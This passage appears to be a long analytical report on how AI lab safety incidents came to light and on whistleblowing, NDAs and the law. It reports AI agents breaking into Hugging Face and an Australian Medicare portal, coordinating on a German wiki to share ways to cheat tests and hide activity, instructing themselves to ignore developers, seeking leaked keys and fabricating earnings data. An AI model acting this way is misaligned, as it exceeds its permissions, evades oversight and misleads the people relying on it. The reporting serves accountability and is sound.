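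The Times also described a wider pattern of neglected security. In Business Standard's reprint, independent researchers said they had found bugs that let them read OpenAI employees' internal communications, and others that would have exposed the company's code and users' conversations. They said OpenAI at first disregarded them.

In October OpenAI disclosed that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room. Five people told Reuters that some employees had raised security concerns even before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). Their accounts make the security complaints look more widespread, although readers cannot know whether any of the five also spoke to the Times.

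### A German wiki

While OpenAI was preparing its August report, two outside researchers were searching the internet for traces of AI agents acting without permission. Sydney Von Arx, who runs the safety nonprofit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd found more than 15,000 edits by agents on DseWiki, a little-used German site for programmers. About half the accounts had names that suggested a link to OpenAI. The agents had used the site to share ways to cheat on tests and hide their activity.

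The researchers gave their report to Reuters before publishing it. Seetharaman and Satter (2026) reported in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* on 4 September that, according to two people familiar with the matter, OpenAI officials had known about the episode for weeks and kept quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face affair. Four people said some of OpenAI's investigators had wanted to look more widely at such behaviour but met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers.

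OpenAI called the claim about its lawyers false. It also complained that it could not respond properly because Reuters and the researchers had refused to show it the report. Reuters may have wanted to keep the company from announcing the discovery first, but a newsroom that withholds its main evidence gets less from asking for a response, since the company can't point out errors in evidence it hasn't seen.

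OpenAI confirmed the incident after the story appeared. It did not say when it learned of the agents' activity, so the most serious allegation still rests on unnamed sources and some indirect evidence. According to Nightingale's report, the agents stopped soon after visitors linked to OpenAI came to the site. The timing suggests somebody at the company knew, but it does not show whether an executive did.

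The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. Nolan wrote that the European Commission confirmed receiving a report from OpenAI about the wiki but would not say when. If the report arrived in August, OpenAI had told a regulator but not the public. If it arrived after 4 September, the press may have prompted it.

American law did not require OpenAI to tell anyone. After the Hugging Face break-in, Casar and another Democratic congressman, Pat Ryan, had asked the company whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan said it refused to answer. In its update of 28 July, OpenAI said only that it had found nothing else as severe or as large. That statement could be accurate even if OpenAI already knew about the wiki, because using a public site as a message board is much less serious than breaking into a company.

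Once people knew what to look for, they found more sites that the agents had used. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) described volunteers who kept discovering new ones. In Reuters' *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, Satter and Seetharaman (2026) compared the findings of six sets of investigators, who matched usernames and pieces of text from the German wiki with messages elsewhere. One researcher counted 18 further sites, and Von Arx's group counted 23. Reuters could not verify every site, but all the investigators it interviewed agreed there were more than ten. One of the wiki hosts, a retired software developer in Austria, said OpenAI had not contacted him.

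### The incidents OpenAI published

OpenAI responded to the wiki story by arguing that the industry had no standard for disclosing such incidents, and said it was developing its own procedure. Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* that the company published the procedure on 16 September and disclosed six incidents with it.

In one incident, an unreleased model wrote instructions in its own notes to ignore messages from developers. In another, a model searched GitHub for other people's leaked access keys, and made up a company's earnings when it could not find the figures. Twice, in October and January, models uploaded files to public websites without asking the user. OpenAI also included the agents' message board, which it had already described at Black Hat.

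Under the new procedure, any employee can flag a suspected case, and staff can appeal a decision not to publish to senior leaders. OpenAI promised to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a small investigation within twelve. Complex cases, which usually involve someone outside the company, have no such deadline. That exception makes sense when another organisation needs time to repair its systems, but it also covers the incidents most likely to have hurt somebody.

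Fortune reported that by 16 October the company had published 19 cases, most from May or June. It is unclear how much of this openness was due to reporters. On 21 July, OpenAI promised a technical report on the Hugging Face attack, before Reuters revealed how late the company had noticed it. OpenAI announced the disclosure procedure only after the wiki story, although it may have started work on it earlier. Axios reported that in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta also said their models had hacked real systems during testing.

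### The Medicare portal

The six incidents did not include one that OpenAI's security team had recorded more than a month earlier. On 18 June (19 June in Canberra), an OpenAI agent doing research on medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved some non-public data. The government later said the agent had not accessed personal information.

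OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI notified Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a detailed timeline of what followed. OpenAI emailed about a "security vulnerability" to an address for public reports of security problems, and nobody read the email for almost 36 hours. The agency confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email.

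Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, after a phone call with Sam Altman. He said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell the government and had done so in an unacceptable way, according to *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. The story dates the breach to 18 July, but the government's records date it to a month earlier. Albanese also announced an inquiry into whether OpenAI could face criminal charges and why Australian agencies had not noticed the breach themselves.

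It took 97 days for the public to hear of the breach. For most of that time, there was little for a reporter to find. OpenAI itself may not have known about the breach until its review in the summer, so its employees may have had nothing to leak before then. Somebody at OpenAI knew from 12 August, and a growing number of Australian officials knew from 11 September, but the prime minister announced the breach before any newspaper reported it.

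### How the Australian records came out

The records became public when Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament on 23 November, after a request from Senator Fatima Payman. Information Age mentions no freedom-of-information request. The ABC, Australia's public broadcaster, had separately obtained OpenAI's email to Services Australia.

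These papers were awkward for the government as well as for OpenAI. They document the unread email and the nine days it took to alert the prime minister's office, and show that government staff worried OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready. In September, Albanese had mainly criticized the company's delay, and the documents let reporters cover the government's role as well.

A reporter could have requested the same papers under Australia's Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask a federal agency for documents and normally gives the agency 30 days to decide. A request made on the day of Albanese's announcement might have produced some of them in late October, a month before Gallagher tabled them. But the agency could have withheld passages that would help another hacker, and decisions often come after the deadline.

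These laws have two serious limits for anyone investigating an AI lab. A request has to describe the documents, which is difficult before anyone outside the lab knows that something has happened. A reporter can partly get around this by regularly asking agencies for all security notices from AI companies. The laws also apply only to public bodies, so a reporter can't use them to get a test report that never leaves OpenAI.

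Even when a government has a company's documents, it may have to keep them secret. The US Freedom of Information Act exempts confidential commercial information from disclosure. In 2019, the Supreme Court ruled against the South Dakota newspaper Argus Leader, holding that information qualifies if the company normally keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The company need not show that publication would cause it substantial competitive harm. A lab could argue that this exemption covers much of what it tells a federal agency about its tests.

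State investigations could also make documents public. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in in August, and other states asked it to preserve documents, according to Axios. If a state sues, some of those documents may end up in a public court file. Until then, public-records laws usually let investigators keep material from an open case confidential.

### What reporters found first

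The delay before publication, and who ended it, varied a great deal from one disclosure to the next.

| What became public | When OpenAI knew | Who made it public, and when |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face | 20 July | OpenAI, 21 July |
| Staff had let the hacking test continue after an alert | 27 June | OpenAI, 26 August |
| Agents had taken over a German wiki | Weeks before 4 September, according to unnamed sources | Outside researchers and Reuters, 4 September |
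| An agent had broken into the Medicare portal | By 12 August | Albanese, 24 September |
| Employees had warned executives about monitoring | Months before the break-in, according to unnamed sources | The New York Times, 29 September |

Reporters were not the first to discover the break-in, the Medicare breach, the agents' edits to the wiki or the alert of 27 June, although several people at OpenAI must have known about the alert. The evidence for most of these events was in enormous logs or on obscure websites, and even OpenAI needed weeks and automated tools to make sense of its own logs. Hugging Face's security team and Von Arx's volunteers were better equipped than a newsroom to find this evidence.

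Reporters mostly uncovered facts about people at OpenAI. A month before OpenAI published its own dates, Reuters revealed how late the company had noticed the break-in. It also reported that officials had kept quiet about the wiki. The Times reported a possible motive for the weak monitoring, which neither of the August reports had examined. OpenAI had little reason to volunteer any of this, and the outside researchers it let in had not been asked to look for it.

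The dates of the attack were the least important of these contributions. Hugging Face was already preparing a timeline when Wolf spoke to Reuters, and published its report within days, so readers would soon have learned the dates anyway. It is much less certain that they would have learned about the wiki. OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in within a day of discovering it, but by then Hugging Face had announced the attack and called in law enforcement. The wiki's operator had spent hours deleting the agents' messages and had nobody to report them to.

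## What keeps AI lab staff silent, and who speaks anyway

Reporters have learned much of what they know about OpenAI's managers from current and former employees, most of whom withheld their names. Until May 2024, former employees had an extra reason to keep quiet, and many had promised not to mention it.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

On 17 May 2024, Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI gave departing employees papers combining an NDA with a nondisparagement agreement. According to her article, as quoted by Willison (2024), the papers barred former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives and even from acknowledging that the NDA existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity.

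Equity vests once an employee has worked long enough to own it. OpenAI was therefore asking departing employees to stay silent to keep pay they had already earned, and offering them nothing new in return. A California employment lawyer told Vox that the threat to take it away was "egregious and unusual", according to Business Insider.

Piper's second story, on 22 May, drew on hundreds of pages of leaked documents. In two of the cases she reviewed, the departing employee had seven days to sign. One employee asked for another week to read the papers, and an OpenAI representative replied that the agreement had to be signed within seven days. Another asked for two more weeks and was told that not signing "could impact your equity".

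A third person refused the first version and sought legal advice. OpenAI then threatened to bar him from future tender offers instead of cancelling his equity. Because OpenAI was a private company, its staff could not sell their equity on a stock exchange and had to wait for a tender offer, an occasional sale that the company organises. The ban would have left him with equity he could not sell.

The ban on mentioning the agreement shielded its other terms from scrutiny. Departing employees had to decide whether to sign without knowing what earlier leavers had done, and reporters could not ask former staff why they never criticised OpenAI and expect to learn the reason.

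AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* recounts how the secret came out. Kokotajlo had worked on governance and forecasting at OpenAI for two years when he resigned in April 2024 without signing. On 11 May he confirmed this in a comment on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, and added that he had given up equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth. The comment spread widely, and Piper's first story referred to it. AIWI quotes the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz as saying everyone before Kokotajlo had signed. Vox's documents show that at least one other person refused at first, but Kokotajlo was the one who said so in public.

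### What a leaver stood to lose

News outlets estimated Kokotajlo's equity at $1.7 million to $2 million. If that was 85% of what his family owned, their other assets were worth about $300,000 to $350,000.

A hypothetical OpenAI employee has $2 million in vested equity and $350,000 in other savings. If she signs the non-disparagement agreement, she keeps the equity as long as she never criticises the company. If she refuses, she loses it only if OpenAI carries out its threat to take it away. If she thinks the chance of that is 10%, her expected loss is $200,000, more than half of her other savings. At 50%, it is $1 million. She may have only a week to make this estimate, and nobody who has already signed can legally tell her about the agreement.

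An employee who takes the risk of refusing to sign the exit papers gains only the right to criticise. Kokotajlo pointed out that he was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined, so refusing did not free him to give a test report to a journalist. He also wrote that he was not yet sure what he would want to say. Few people would risk $2 million for the right to make some unspecified criticism later. The hundreds who signed may have included many with no complaint at the time and some with serious ones.

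OpenAI says it never cancelled anyone's vested equity, but the threat was enough to silence anyone who believed it.

### What the executives had signed

Altman apologised on X the day after Vox's first story, but the leaked documents in Vox's second story made parts of his apology hard to believe.

| What the executives said | What Vox's documents contained |
|---|---|
| Altman on the threat to cancel equity: "i did not know this was happening and i should have" | His signature, dated 10 April 2023, on incorporation papers that let OpenAI cancel former employees' equity or stop them from selling it |
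| Kwon, in a message to staff: the provision dated from 2019, and the team had caught it about a month earlier | His signature on a separation letter that told leavers they had to sign a release to keep their vested units |
| Altman: "vested equity is vested equity, full stop" | A later letter that barred a leaver from tender offers unless he signed |

Gizmodo took the documents to suggest that Altman did know about the clauses. His signature shows that he had the chance to know, though chief executives often sign long legal papers without reading every clause. Kwon's letter is harder to explain because it stated the condition in one plain sentence. When Vox asked how the clauses had got into the incorporation papers without Altman's knowledge, OpenAI did not answer directly.

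In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. One of them, Todor Markov, made a stronger accusation, declaring under his own name that Altman had "directly lied to employees about the extent of his knowledge", according to Fortune (2025). Markov had moved to Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, and Musk owns another competitor.

### How OpenAI backed down

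On 23 May, six days after the first story, OpenAI told former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units". It also released most of them from their nondisparagement agreements, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported. It did not release those whose agreements also barred OpenAI from criticising them.

AIWI cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed, and counts five who have said publicly that OpenAI released them. The number released may be higher, since people have no particular reason to announce their release. Piper said she was confident that the company had released people widely.

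Few stories about an AI lab have had such a quick and clear effect. In a later interview, Piper said that OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours of the first article. The story had advantages that most stories about labs lack. The evidence was a contract, which a reporter can read without an engineer's help. OpenAI could hardly call the contract a trade secret, and the company could fix the problem with an email, without delaying a product or losing users. Its staff were angry too, since many of them had millions of dollars in equity and would one day be given the same contract.

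Anthropic had used similar terms in its standard severance agreements. In July 2024, co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had been removing them since 1 June and would not enforce the old ones. But these were voluntary promises. AIWI quotes the legal publication Lawfare as pointing out that the law that had allowed OpenAI's agreements had not changed, so another lab could still propose such agreements.

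### The Right to Warn letter and the complaint to the SEC

On 4 June 2024 thirteen current and former employees, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies to stop enforcing nondisparagement agreements, create an anonymous way to report concerns, and support a culture of open criticism. They also asked companies not to punish staff who made confidential information about risks public after other channels had failed. This last request mattered most to reporters, because it would have protected an engineer who made a test report public in those circumstances. VentureBeat printed the full text of the letter.

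The signatures indicate how safe people felt. Five of the thirteen signatories still worked at the company they were writing about, and four of those five, all at OpenAI, stayed anonymous. Only two of the eight former employees withheld their names. The one current employee who gave his name, Neel Nanda, worked at Google DeepMind.

OpenAI's spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, replied that the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". She also pointed to an anonymous employee hotline opened two months earlier.

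In July OpenAI whistleblowers wrote to the SEC about a complaint they had filed with it, alleging that OpenAI's severance, nondisclosure and employee agreements were illegally restrictive, according to Press Herald (2024). The Washington Post made the complaint public on 13 July, according to Whistleblower Network News. Haugen's lawyers had used Facebook's statements to investors to bring its research before the SEC. The OpenAI complaint challenged the company's contracts, on the ground that they discouraged people from talking to regulators. AIWI says it is not publicly known whether the SEC acted on the complaint.

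Politicians responded faster. Five U.S. senators wrote to Altman that month to ask how employees could raise concerns and whether OpenAI protected them from retaliation. They also asked whether any employees had raised concerns about the company's cybersecurity, and Reuters' later reporting suggests that some had.

### General warnings and specific facts

The Right to Warn letter disappointed readers who wanted details. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, published the same day, found only one specific complaint in the accompanying New York Times interview. Kokotajlo said some employees believed that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer suggested that the signatories' confidentiality agreements might explain why they said so little.

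The one specific complaint from Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, turned out to be right. Warren and Trahan, two Democratic members of Congress, later wrote to Altman that Microsoft had tested the unreleased GPT-4 in Bing in India in 2022, before OpenAI's safety board approved it. Microsoft had changed its account after Kokotajlo spoke. A reader in June 2024 could not tell that his claim was more accurate than Microsoft's denial.

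General warnings can reach far more people. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years and posted that the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all". A senior colleague publicly agreed with him (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026, *‘Gambling with our lives’*). About 100 million people saw the posts, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune (2026, *'Gambling with our lives'*). One House Democrat said that Congress should "act with urgency" (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). The speaker of New York's city council invited Coxon to a hearing in October and urged other AI whistleblowers to testify (The Straits Times, 2026, *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing*).

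Coxon reached the public without a newspaper. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, had also announced his resignation directly on X, in a letter warning that "the world is in peril", as 10News reported. Such warnings carry weight because of who gives them, but they leave a reporter with little to verify, because a statement that AI could escape human control is a prediction. A statement that managers let a test continue after an alert describes an event, which a reporter can check against logs and other witnesses. Statements about specific events are more useful to an investigation and more likely to breach an NDA.

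Speaking in general terms also seems safer for a career. According to AIWI, William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, who signed the Right to Warn letter as former OpenAI employees, went on to work at Anthropic. Nanda leads a research team at Google DeepMind, and Kokotajlo and another signatory, Jacob Hilton, run research organisations. So at least five of the seven named signatories found or kept good jobs in the field. As far as anyone knows, none of them had given a newspaper a secret document, so their careers are weak evidence of what would happen to someone who did.

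### Reporting concerns inside the company

An employee who trusts her company to investigate may never need a reporter. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024 and expanded it in January 2026. According to AIWI, the policy prohibits retaliation and tells employees that they may report to government agencies such as the SEC. Different legal rules apply to employees who talk to a newspaper.

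AIWI found several weaknesses in the policy. OpenAI's promise not to retaliate may be voluntary, so an employee might be unable to enforce it in court. It is unclear how independent the investigators are of the executives and lawyers a complaint might concern. The policy also doesn't promise that OpenAI won't use attorney-client privilege to keep an internal investigation and its findings from an employee who later sues, even if she reported the danger and took part in the inquiry.

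As of January 2026, OpenAI was still the only major AI company to have published its full whistleblowing policy. Anthropic had described its own and promised to publish it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, scored companies in an index on whether they make clear that NDAs and nondisparagement agreements do not prevent employees from reporting safety problems. Anthropic got 10 out of 10, OpenAI and Google got 7, and Meta, xAI and three Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba) got 0.

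These scores measure what companies have put in writing. OpenAI had a published policy and a hotline when two of its employees reportedly warned executives about poor monitoring. An anti-retaliation rule would not have helped them, because the problem they reportedly faced was that the executives did not act.

### Thirty whistleblowers

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, studied what moves people to report wrongdoing and what discourages them. They randomly sampled 30 people from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one from Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, a whistleblower support group. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries, including intelligence, energy and aircraft. For each case, they spent 90 minutes to three hours reading interviews and news articles, and filled in 58 fields.

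At least 87% of the 30 people seemed to have a moral motive, but many also had others. At least a third held a grudge, and at least 27% hoped for money. Because people have a reason to describe their own motives as noble, Beri and Baker compared several accounts of each case and marked a motive as unclear when the evidence was thin.

Half of the whistleblowers made their first report to someone outside the organisation, and at least 83% made their last report outside it. Shultz followed much the same path at Theranos. But "outside" includes regulators, lawyers and the police as well as journalists, so the 83% figure does not show how many people eventually talked to the press.

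Beri and Baker confirmed that 17 of the 30 whistleblowers in their sample suffered retaliation and could not tell whether three others did, so the rate was between 57% and 67%. Whistleblowing damaged the careers of 43–57% of the sample and helped those of 17–30%.

They also recorded what had made each person hesitate.

| Possible deterrent | Present | Absent | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing social standing | 14 | 7 | 9 |
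| Retaliation | 13 | 5 | 12 |
| Doubt that anyone would act on the report | 12 | 5 | 13 |
| Legal consequences | 5 | 12 | 13 |
| Harm to the organisation | 2 | 25 | 3 |

Among the cases with a clear answer, doubt that anyone would act was about as common as fear of retaliation (12 of 17, compared with 13 of 18). A company or regulator that visibly acts on reports might therefore get more of them, even without stronger protection. A newspaper can offer similar evidence that speaking up leads to action, since employees can see from its past stories whether it publishes what people tell it.

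Only five of the 30 are known to have worried about legal consequences. AI lab staff may worry more, because many have signed contracts under which they could be sued or lose their equity. They may also have more to lose socially. Beri and Baker describe a tight-knit AI industry in which the same small circle of researchers work together during the week and meet at weekends.

Only four of the 30 sought anonymity, and all four gave their information to journalists or to WikiLeaks. Two of them, Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, were soon identified. That proportion is not a reliable estimate of how often anonymous sources get caught, because the lists contain famous people, and an anonymous source who is never identified rarely becomes famous.

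The same problem affects the other results. Every whistleblower in the sample got a report heard. If a company fired someone quietly and no newspaper ran the story, that person could not appear on either list. The sample also lacks people who saw the same wrongdoing and kept quiet. If 87% of those silent witnesses also had a moral motive, then conscience does not explain who speaks. Beri and Baker collected some information on silent colleagues but thought it too sparse to publish.

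This figure could overstate or understate how common retaliation is. Dramatic firings are more newsworthy, which would push it up, while people whose employers silence them completely never make the list, which would push it down. The sample is also small. Even if it were a random sample of all whistleblowers, 17 cases out of 30 would be consistent with a true rate from about 39% to 73%. Still, retaliation was also common among the employees Dyck and colleagues studied. None of the 30 people on the list worked at a frontier AI lab.

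### Three dismissals in October 2026

On 1 October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the evaluator OpenAI had brought in. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

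OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct by all three, but did not describe the misconduct. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes a company statement that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

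The three published a four-page letter on 8 October, and each gave a separate explanation for being fired. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, but never in writing, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access to it for recruiting, and she had asked IT to remove that access when she no longer needed it. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. He had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI models easy to monitor and, according to the letter, took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything.

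Later in the month, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) said that OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, was one of the three outsiders OpenAI had let in to study the Hugging Face agents. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reported that the company suspected the researchers of leaking model designs to him. The researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company.

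Outsiders can't tell which of these accounts is right, because OpenAI has not said which rule each person broke and the three describe different accusations. A company can have good reasons to withhold such details, since explaining what someone leaked may reveal the secret or invite a lawsuit. OpenAI also had reason to be nervous, because the dismissals followed the arrest of one of its engineers, who was accused of bugging an executive meeting room. But Korbak's contact with METR was part of his duties, so if he broke a rule, it must have been in how he handled that contact or in what he passed on.

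In April 2024 OpenAI reportedly fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its superalignment team, for leaking. Aschenbrenner said the leak was a document he had shared with outside researchers for comments. He also said the company had told him that he was fired rather than warned because of a memo he wrote about its poor security.

### What the dismissals may tell a possible source

The dispute mainly concerned an outside evaluator, but it also involved the press. On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, had published an article about concerns that OpenAI's Astra model would be hard to monitor. In their letter, the three denied being the article's source. They evidently thought that colleagues or OpenAI suspected them.

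If the company will fire people over contact with an evaluator it invited in, an employee thinking of calling a reporter might conclude that talking to a journalist is even more dangerous. Or she might decide that official channels are no safer than a newspaper, and go straight to the newspaper. Wang warned colleagues that those who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next". If OpenAI is right, careful employees have nothing to fear, but they can't be sure what counts as careful because the company won't say what the three did wrong.

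Many journalists ask sources to use Signal's disappearing messages, because messages that no longer exist can't expose anyone. The timer deletes the text after a set period, but someone holding the phone can still see who the other person was and that the timer was on. This can backfire in a dispute with an employer. The company sees a deleted conversation with an outsider and suspects the worst, and the employee has destroyed the record that might have cleared her. A source can avoid the problem by never using a phone that her employer might ask to inspect.

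The three also said that their dismissals were making current employees afraid to speak. They had talked to former colleagues, but they had an interest in making this claim, and such fear is hard to observe from outside.

On 29 October twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar, asked Altman to promise not to fire people who share safety information. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies, and wanted answers by 13 November. They complained that OpenAI's reply to an earlier letter from Casar had left out the two employees' warnings about monitoring, an omission Congress learned of only because The New York Times later reported the warnings.

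Hugging Face, two volunteer researchers and the Australian prime minister have all announced safety incidents that OpenAI caused. Nolan (2026) therefore overstated the labs' control in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, which argued that AI labs alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. But the public can learn about incidents that leave no trace outside a lab only from the lab itself or from people willing to risk what happened to Korbak, Wang and Balesni.

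### Help for people who are thinking of speaking

Haugen had a lawyer from Whistleblower Aid before she released anything. AI lab staff can now get similar help from several places. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, represented the Right to Warn group for free. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) offers confidential and anonymous conversations, access to outside experts and free legal advice. It also campaigns for labs to publish their whistleblowing policies.

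Expert advice may be especially useful in AI, where an employee can have trouble telling whether what she saw was dangerous or just untidy. Beri and Baker recommend, for the same reason, that any government whistleblower office for AI include an advice service. Someone who learns that her worry has an innocent explanation can drop it without risking her job, and reporters get fewer false leads.

Psst, a nonprofit for technology workers, tries to help people who do not want to be the only accuser. Workers can leave information in its encrypted online "safe", and its lawyers can look for others who have left something similar. A worker can wait for a match before coming forward. This could also help a newsroom find a second source.

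A match is much more likely when more people know the secret. Suppose five people have read a damaging test report and each has a 20% chance of depositing something, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is 67%, but the chance that at least two do, which a match requires, is only 26%. With a dozen people, about as many as debated the Tumbler Ridge account, the chance of a match rises to 73%.

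Fear makes matching much less effective. If a round of dismissals cuts each person's chance of reporting from 20% to 10%, the chance of a match among the five falls from 26% to 8%. The real effect could be larger or smaller, because colleagues influence each other. A reporter would still have to check that two matching reports were independent.

None of these groups can replace a salary or $2 million in equity. Beri and Baker therefore suggest paying AI whistleblowers a share of any fine that results from their report. The SEC already pays 10–30%. At those rates, it would take a fine of about $6.7 million to $20 million to make up for losing $2 million in equity. In its 2024 financial year, the SEC received roughly 25,000 tips but rewarded only 47 people. An employee who reported a reckless but legal decision would get nothing, because there would be no fine. Rewards also go to people who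 inform the government, which could lead some insiders to take their evidence there instead of to a reporter.

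## What the law lets an AI lab employee tell a reporter

An employee who tells a newspaper about a danger inside an AI lab has little legal protection in California, where most of the labs are. She may have some in London or Dublin, but usually only if she has already told someone else.

A protected disclosure is a report that an employer can't legally punish someone for making. Suppose an engineer discovers that her company released a model without running its usual test of whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. Nobody has been harmed. In its published safety framework, the company promises to run such tests where appropriate, so she can't tell whether the company broke its own rules, and she knows of no law that plainly required the test. She works on the software that delivers the model to customers, and she signed an NDA when she joined. She could tell her manager,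 an authority, a lawyer or a reporter, and she might work in San Francisco, London or Dublin.

### San Francisco

California employers can dismiss staff for almost any reason, so the engineer needs a specific law to protect her. The main one is section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code, which covers employees in every industry. It forbids employers from punishing someone for reporting a violation of the law to a government agency, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate it. The employee is protected even if she is wrong, as long as she had reasonable cause to believe the violation happened.

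The section does not protect someone who reports a serious danger that breaks no law. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the legal research institute LawAI, calls this the section's most important gap. It can also take years to settle whether something is legal. The guide gives the example of Napster, a file-sharing service founded in 1999. American courts were still deciding in 2005 whether its successors were legal.

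An engineer in New York would be better off. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, New York protects employees and contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if only one person is at risk. Illinois has a similar rule for employees.

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) partly closes the state's gap by turning some safety promises into legal duties. A company that uses more than 10^26 calculations to train a model and takes in more than $500 million a year must publish a safety framework and comply with it. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about either, and it can be penalized up to $1 million for each violation.

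The engineer should therefore compare the company's published documents with what she knows. If the framework promised the test without exceptions, skipping it was illegal. If the summary implied that the test took place, that may also have been illegal. In either case, section 1102.5 protects her when she reports it to a manager or an official, whatever her job is. If the framework promised to test only "where appropriate", the company could dispute that it broke the promise, but she needs only reasonable cause to believe that it did.

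If she can point only to a danger, her position is much weaker. SB 53 protects people who report a danger only if they are "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI notes that a court could read this to include anyone who works on information security, or only a few members of the safety team. The engineer in the example might not qualify, and contractors almost certainly don't. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed who qualifies.

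The danger must also be extreme. SB 53 requires a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. The OpenAI employees who discussed the Tumbler Ridge account could not have relied on this rule even if it had been in force, because they were worried about one person with a gun.

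A biological weapon is on the list, but the engineer must also have reasonable cause to believe that the model is dangerous, and the best evidence would have come from the test that the company skipped. Results from an earlier model might be enough, but a general feeling that skipping tests is reckless probably would not be.

Covered employees may report a danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. LawAI notes that "federal authority" is undefined and may not include members of Congress. The list does not include reporters or outside evaluators such as METR, which Korbak was in contact with before OpenAI fired him.

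Reporters can't get employees' reports from the government either, because SB 53 exempts them, along with companies' own reports of critical safety incidents, from California's Public Records Act. From 2027, the attorney general must publish an annual summary of what employees reported, in anonymised and combined form.

### Trade secrets and the SEC

To explain what the company skipped, the engineer may have to reveal a trade secret. Section 1833(b) of title 18 of the US Code, which Congress added in 2016, gives people immunity for doing so under narrow conditions. The official text, govinfo's *Exceptions to prohibitions*, requires them to disclose the secret "in confidence" to a federal, state or local official or to an attorney, and "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". The immunity also covers disclosure in a document filed with a court under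 seal.

The engineer could therefore show a lawyer the test plan to find out whether skipping the test was illegal. If the lawyer concludes that skipping it was dangerous but legal, section 1833(b) no longer clearly covers a report to an official. SB 53 might still protect a covered employee from dismissal for making that report, but it does not give immunity for disclosing trade secrets.

A reporter is neither an official nor an attorney. Section 1833(b) allows people to disclose a secret to an official "indirectly", so a source could argue that a newspaper story counts because officials read it. But someone who gives a reporter a secret for publication is not disclosing it in confidence, as the section requires.

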